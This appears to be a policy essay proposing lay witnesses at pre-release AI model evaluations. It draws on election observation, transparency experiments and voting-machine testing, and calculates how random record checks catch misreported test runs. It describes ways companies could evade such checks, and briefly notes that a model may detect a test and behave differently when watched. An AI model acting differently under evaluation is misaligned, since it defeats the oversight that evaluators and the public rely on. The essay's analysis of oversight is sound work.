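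A second experiment had a more encouraging result. After Tunisia's presidential election that December, Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, told people that observers from one of five places had monitored the vote, without saying what the observers had concluded. On average, this did not change how credible people found the election, but those who heard about observers from the Arab League, an organisation of Arab states, were more likely to find it credible. The effect was concentrated among people who had not supported the winner, Beji Caid Essebsi, and so had more room to change their minds.

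Tunisians tended to see the Arab League's observers as capable and unbiased. They thought the African Union's observers were at least as neutral but no more capable than the Americans, and hearing about them didn't help. The difference between people who heard about the Arab League's observers and people who heard nothing fell just short of statistical significance. The result is also from a single, generally clean election, so it is suggestive at best.

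Experts have criticised the Arab League's missions as ad hoc and ineffective, so the observers who gained the most trust may not have been the ones who most deserved it. An AI company that wanted to look good could choose a likeable, well-known witness who would notice very little.

### When observers disagree

Some governments already choose their observers this way. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) found in *Zombies Ahead* that the number of organisations doing high-quality monitoring has levelled off, while the number of low-quality "zombie" monitors keeps growing. They argue that countries with ties to autocratic powers are more likely to host zombie monitors.

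Friendly observers can be useful to a government even if they convince few people. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, Commonwealth observers were highly critical, a group of West African states praised the vote, and a group of southern African states took a position in between (Kelley, in *The Good, the Bad*). *Competing Verdicts*, a study of 115 countries by Morrison, Savun and colleagues, found that such disagreement was followed by fewer protests and disputes, and attributes this to greater uncertainty about the election's quality. Leaders also question critical observers' motives and cite kinder verdicts from politically friendly groups (*Blaming the Refs*).

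Honest witnesses can disagree too, so having only one would be a poor solution. But if a company picks all the witnesses, and three are satisfied while one is worried, readers cannot tell whether the worried one was wrong or the other three weren't paying attention.

Election officials can also try to raise confidence with an audit, in which people check a sample of paper ballots against the machines' totals. *Trust in the Count* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with Americans in which the way officials conducted an audit, including who carried it out, affected confidence more than the size of the error it found. That fits the Tunisian results, though it is a little worrying, since the size of the error determines whether the right candidate won.

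### Experiments on openness in government

Researchers have also tested whether people trust public bodies more when they can see how those bodies make decisions. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. In both countries, greater openness had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it.

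In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht found that describing how health officials set priorities tended to lower trust in health care. The description may have reminded people that officials have to set priorities at all, so some patients go without care. Someone who learns that a company tests whether its chatbot can help with biological weapons could react the same way, however careful the test.

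De Fine Licht later worked with Naurin and others on *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), in which people read about decisions in schools. Openness did make people more willing to accept how a decision was made, but a careful explanation from the decision-makers afterwards was usually enough. Letting people see the discussion worked better only when the discussion was close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

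These experiments measured how people reacted to descriptions, and a careful explanation can win acceptance whether or not it is true. Companies could take the results as a reason to publish better system cards and keep witnesses out, but a witness could help the public find out whether what the cards say is true.

### Testing voting machines in public

American election officials often test their voting machines in public before an election. This is one of the closest parallels to a layperson watching an AI evaluation, because the visitor sees staff give a machine some inputs and check what comes out. A typical test of a ballot scanner goes like this:

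1. Officials mark a set of test ballots so that they know how many votes each candidate should get.
2. They print a report showing that the machine's counters stand at zero.
3. They feed in the ballots and print the totals.
4. They compare the totals with the expected ones, and find and fix the cause of any difference.
5. They set the counters back to zero, seal the machine and record the numbers on the seals.

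A visitor can follow all of this and add up the votes themselves if the set of ballots is small enough. Florida requires a public test with advance notice. It also lets each political party send a computer expert to watch, so the law does not rely on lay observers alone.

A test like this can reveal a broken scanner or a ballot setup mistake, but only if the test ballots are well designed. If every candidate should get ten votes, the totals will look right even if the machine has swapped two candidates. A layperson can understand this once somebody explains it, and can ask whether the expected totals are all different.

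Even then, mistakes get through. In November 2023, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found that paper printouts from the voting machines had swapped their answers on whether two judges should keep their seats. The error appeared only if a voter chose yes for one judge and no for the other. The manufacturer blamed human error in setting up the machines, and the county's testing had not caught it.

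The test also cannot rule out deliberate fraud. A programmer could write software that counts correctly during a test and miscounts on election day, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. AI evaluators face a harder problem, because a model may detect a test without anyone having programmed it to. Election officials can also count the paper ballots afterwards, but there is no equivalent record of how an AI model should have behaved.

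Few members of the public seem to attend the tests, though nobody appears to keep a national count. The tests often take place during weekday working hours, and officials may announce them in legal notices that few people read. A successful test is also dull, since a visitor might spend a morning watching a machine produce the expected numbers. People who distrust the machines may not know they can attend, or may think the test is for show.

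A poorly attended test can still do some good, because staff have to prepare for visitors who might come. But it will do little for public confidence unless someone doubters trust attends and tells them about it. The Tunisian experiments suggest that a representative of the party most likely to complain would be a better observer than someone friendly to the election office.

### Three effects of watching

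Observers can improve conduct where they are present, push misconduct elsewhere, and change what people believe. Any of these can happen without the others. AI staff might follow their test plan more carefully in front of a witness while the company schedules potentially embarrassing runs for a day when no witness is there. The public might trust the results more or less for reasons unrelated to either.

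A company or regulator trying out lay witnesses would therefore have to measure the effects separately. It could send witnesses to randomly chosen sessions and compare how closely staff followed the plan with and without them. Checking for displacement would require the records of every run, including those the company had not scheduled as tests. A survey could show whether people's confidence changed, but it would have to vary who the witness was and what they reported. Testing only a well-liked witness with good news would reveal little about how the public would respond to a stranger with bad news.

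## How lay witnesses could work at an AI evaluation, and the objections

Nobody appears to have proposed sending lay witnesses, or a press pool, to evaluations of frontier models. People have suggested many other ways to involve the public in overseeing AI, but most would give laypeople no role in the tests.

### Proposals for involving the public

The most common idea is that the public should set the values and experts should do the technical work. Rose (2026) takes this view in *Toward Representative AI Governance* and points to experiments such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a stronger version, in which a randomly selected council of citizens would choose a few model constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, and companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. AI companies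 have also run their own consultations, which DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls "promising, but constrained".

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the blogger Xiyue (2026) thinks assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Judging conduct is the closest of these jobs to a lay witness's. An assembly that meets months later needs evidence of what people did, and a witness's notes could supply some of it.

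*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 15 organisations whose guidance encourages independent audits, for example by members of the public or civil society. In practice, however, only 11% of respondents had involved people whom their system affected but who did not use it, although 32% said such people existed. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested public representatives for government AI purchasing and standards, modelled on the FDA's patient representatives.

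Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists "community audit" among the ways to make AI more accountable, as part of a plan to bring citizens into the United Nations' talks on AI. His own panel of citizens could not get direct access to Britain's invitation-only AI Safety Summit in 2023, as he explained beforehand in *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (Davies, 2023).

Even people who measure public oversight seldom expect the public to see a test. The index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks mainly at whether people can comment on policy and report problems. A witness to an American government review would also have no published rules to check the review against, because only the participating companies will know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

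### Whom people trust to test AI

Pollsters have asked who should run tests, set standards or oversee AI, but they don't seem to have asked whether people would trust a test more if a layperson had watched it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports RAND's survey. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative Gallup survey, which Public Citizen dates to September 2025. The table also uses the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and AIPI both favour stricter rules for AI, so their wording deserves a closer look.

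| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | As AI grows more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first, followed by partnerships between countries or between government and business |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
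| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whom they trust for guidance on AI safety | University researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists all did well; one in five trusted nobody |
| AIPI | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Whether companies or the government should set safety standards and check that companies meet them | Government 62%, companies 24% |
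| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

The answers depend heavily on the choices offered. AIPI offered only companies and the government, so someone who wanted independent experts had to pick the government or say they weren't sure. Gallup's respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and independent experts led the government by 24 percentage points. Verasight asked its question during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over a particular model, and most people had no opinion on it.

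Distrust of the companies is more consistent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Americans agree less on who should do the checking. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, found that 18% of Americans wanted an industry coalition to monitor AI safety, compared with 29% of daily AI users.

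The Future of Life Institute's figures give some support for using reporters as witnesses, but reporters might mainly reassure the people who are least worried. Technology journalists stood out as a trusted source among the 17% of adults who were content for companies to develop human-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The 56% who wanted proof of safety first, or no such AI at all, were more inclined to trust university researchers and were the most likely to trust nobody.

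### A ten-day test with four witnesses

Suppose a company plans ten days of testing before it releases a new model, and agrees to admit four lay witnesses. A public body with no stake in the release, such as a legislature's audit office, runs the selection. It draws two witnesses by lot from adults who have volunteered. News organisations choose the third, a reporter who has to share notes with the rest of the press, as pool reporters do at executions. A group that has publicly criticised the company nominates the fourth. The company can object to a witness over security or a conflict of interest, but the audit office decides and publishes the number of objections. The office also pays the witnesses, each of whom serves only once.

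The witnesses train for two days before the evaluation. They learn to read a test plan, recognise a restarted run and understand the rating scale. They also learn what they cannot conclude, for example that a model is safe because it refused a request. On the second day they watch practice runs in which the trainers have planted mistakes, such as a changed question or an attempt missing from the log. The trainers record how many mistakes each witness catches, so that readers will know how observant the witnesses were.

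| Day | What the company does | What the witnesses do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lodges its test plan and a digital fingerprint of the model file with the audit office | Go through the plan and ask about anything they can't follow |
| 2–7 | Runs the tests | Choose each morning which sessions to attend, and note restarts, changes and refused requests |
| 8 | Has experts rate the model's answers, then files a result for every run | Watch the experts record their ratings |
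| 9 | Opens the raw records of ten runs | Draw the ten at random and compare them with the filed results |
| 10 | Holds a meeting to decide what the results mean | Note who attends and whether anyone disagrees, then write their statements |

Witnesses do not see the model's weights, customers' data, security arrangements, anything that would help somebody build a weapon, or test questions that the company still uses. Under this form of managed access, staff cover such material on the screen but leave the run number, time, number of attempts and score visible. An embedded evaluator who is allowed to read the covered text checks it against the score in a few runs that the witnesses pick.

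Each witness signs an agreement that lists these closed categories and contains no catch-all ban on "non-public information". The company has five working days to ask for cuts to a statement. If the witness objects, the audit office decides, and the witness can tell readers how many cuts there were and which category each fell under. A witness who publishes closed material is liable for the damage. Under the agreement, witnesses also report what people did without naming junior employees, and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for answering a witness's question.

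The four witnesses write their statements separately, before comparing notes. Unlike the members of a clinical trial's monitoring board, they don't try to reach agreement. The audit office publishes all four statements on the day the system card comes out, with the company's reply attached. A witness might report that staff completed 48 of the 50 planned runs, restarted three of them and refused to open one record. The witness would also list the sessions they missed, but would not give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

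A company might well reject these terms, especially the seat at its decision meeting. The comparison of records on the ninth day requires much less goodwill, and its value is the easiest to calculate.

### What ten records can reveal

Suppose the company reports 50 runs and misreports 5 of them, perhaps by recording a success as a failure. If a witness checks 10 runs chosen at random, the first has a 45 in 50 chance of being accurately reported. If it is, the second has a 44 in 49 chance, and so on down to 36 in 41 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives about a 31% chance that all 10 were accurately reported. The witness therefore has about a 69% chance of checking at least one misreported run.

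In general, if the company reports N runs and misreports M of them, and the witness checks n, the chance is

P = 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table gives the chance for a list of 50 runs.

| Misreported runs | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | Over 99% |

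The witness would have to check 22 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five misreported runs, and 48 if only one were misreported. Random checks are good at catching repeated misreporting but would often miss a single lie, which is a serious limit when one successful run could be the one that matters.

A witness may also watch a misreported run and miss the discrepancy. If they spot only half of such discrepancies, the 69% falls to about 42%. The planted mistakes in training would give a rough estimate of how many each witness catches. A discrepancy may also be an honest mistake by staff, so the witness should report the mismatch and leave the motive to somebody who can investigate it.

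If the company had misreported 11 of the 50 runs, a witness who checked ten at random would still find nothing wrong about 6% of the time. A witness who found no discrepancies could therefore say only that misreporting was probably not widespread.

The formula applies only if every run has the same chance of selection. If the company picks the ten, it can choose only from the 45 accurate ones, and the chance of catching it falls to zero. The company also has to file its results before the draw, because otherwise it could correct the results for the ten chosen runs and leave the rest.

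An incomplete list does similar damage. If the company leaves off three of the five bad runs, the witness draws from 47 runs, two of them misreported, and the chance of drawing at least one misreported run drops from 69% to 38%. If it leaves off all five, the witness could check every run on the list and find nothing. A layperson can't tell whether a list is complete by reading it. The embedded evaluator would have to compare it with records that the testers can't easily edit, such as how much computing power the model used each day. Those records could also reveal displacement like that at Ghana's elections.

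### Dangerous knowledge and spoiled questions

A witness who reads a model's advice on making a pathogen could repeat it, deliberately or not. Xiyue raises this worry about citizens' assemblies. But the witness doesn't need to read the advice to confirm that an expert gave it a score of 2, or that the system card reports the same score. If the text is covered, the witness has to trust somebody else about what it says.

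The result itself can be dangerous to report, even if the text is covered. If a witness reports that a model broke into a widely used program, attackers learn where to look before anyone has fixed the flaw. For hacking tests, the audit office would sometimes have to withhold part of a statement until the repair was ready, with a fixed deadline for publishing it so that the delay could not become permanent.

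Test questions are also sensitive, because a leak could let the next model learn the answers, and the company would then have to write a new test. In an article summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would still withhold weapons and hacking datasets, partly to keep them out of training data. Witnesses can leave their notes on the premises and refer to questions by number. The company could also let them publish questions from retired tests. With these precautions, a few witnesses would add little risk, since employees, contractors and outside experts already see the questions.

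### What experts do better

Laypeople cannot judge whether a test measures what it should. The philosopher John Dewey, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics*, thought that citizens did not need the skill to carry out investigations, only "the ability to judge of the bearing of the knowledge supplied by others". That is a good argument for letting citizens decide how much risk to accept, but a weaker one for putting them in the test room as witnesses, who have to check whether the experts supplied their knowledge honestly. Witnesses need only the plan and the records to check this, but they would not be able to tell if an honestly reported test was a bad one.

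Specialists lack some relevant expertise. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* recommends involving people with lived experience, because the effects of AI systems depend on the social setting in which people use them. A nurse might notice that a medical AI test was written for patients who describe every symptom clearly. But she would be more useful helping to write the test than watching it, because by the first of the ten days it would be too late to change much.

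The stronger alternative to a lay witness is an expert evaluator with the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details of safety and security confidential. An expert can examine those details and explain what they mean. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", and calls for independent evaluators. Most people in Gallup's survey also wanted independent evaluators.

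If a company will admit only one outsider, that person should be the expert. A lay witness has two smaller advantages. The witness does not need the company's goodwill, and can also watch the evaluator and report, for example, that the evaluator changed a conclusion after a meeting. Both advantages disappear if the company chooses the witness. They would also shrink if evaluators had secure funding and a legal right to stay, and spending money on those protections might do more good than spending it on witnesses.

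### Friendly witnesses and borrowed credibility

Ten days is long enough for witnesses to start liking the staff, who will probably be clever and worried about the same dangers. A witness who has eaten lunch with them all week may hesitate to write that one of them restarted a run without logging it. Witnesses have less to lose by writing it if they serve only once and take no money from the company. Writing separate statements also helps, because a witness who has become lenient cannot persuade the others to soften a shared account. The drawback of serving only once is inexperience, as with short terms on medical committees.

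It is harder to stop the company from using the witnesses' credibility to advertise its model. The company could announce that members of the public had observed its safety tests, and many readers would take this to mean that the witnesses had found the model safe. If honest witnesses reported no problems, the announcement would be more persuasive, even if the company had chosen easy tests.

Something like this has happened in local government. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines an algorithm that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The county bought the system through a competitive process, commissioned an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and described the process as a model of responsible practice. The stakeholders named in one evaluation included caseworkers, advocacy groups and a family court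 judge, but not the families. Fundamental objections, such as that it is unfair to treat poverty as a sign of risk, dropped out of consideration before the consultation began. A later evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, so it could not address those objections either.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, and found a related problem among expert bodies. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself bring authority over it. They argue that an independent evaluator needs control over priorities,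 methods and publication, and the resources to continue its work.

The four witnesses would fail that standard because they have no say over what the company tests, although they control which sessions they attend, which records they compare and, within limits, what they publish. The best reply is to make these limits hard to miss. Each statement could begin by saying that the witness did not assess whether the model was safe, and the company could agree not to quote from a statement without including that sentence. Witnesses should also be free to walk out and explain why, which would hurt the company more than never having invited them. Even so, a headline can fit "public watched tests" but not the caveats. If the company offers a witness a tour instead of the records, the witness would do better to decline.

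### Tests with nobody in the room

In much testing, software puts questions to a model thousands of times, often overnight, and other software marks the answers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation has to be continuous and repeated, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Four witnesses in a room for ten days would see little more than a progress bar, and they would miss any later tests.

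For these tests the witness has to rely on records instead of watching. A small random sample can catch widespread misreporting even in a long list. If a company reports 5,000 automated runs and misreports a tenth of them, a witness who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of finding a misreported one. But if it misreports only five, the chance is about 1%. To check more runs, the audit office could draw a new sample every month and have software compare all the records. The layperson would then choose the sample and confirm that somebody ran the comparison.

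In a heavily automated evaluation, people still have to decide when to throw out a run as faulty, change a threshold or approve a release. A witness can ask for the reason and write it down. The public would probably learn more from a witness who spent one day going through the list of discarded runs than from one who spent nine days watching the screens.
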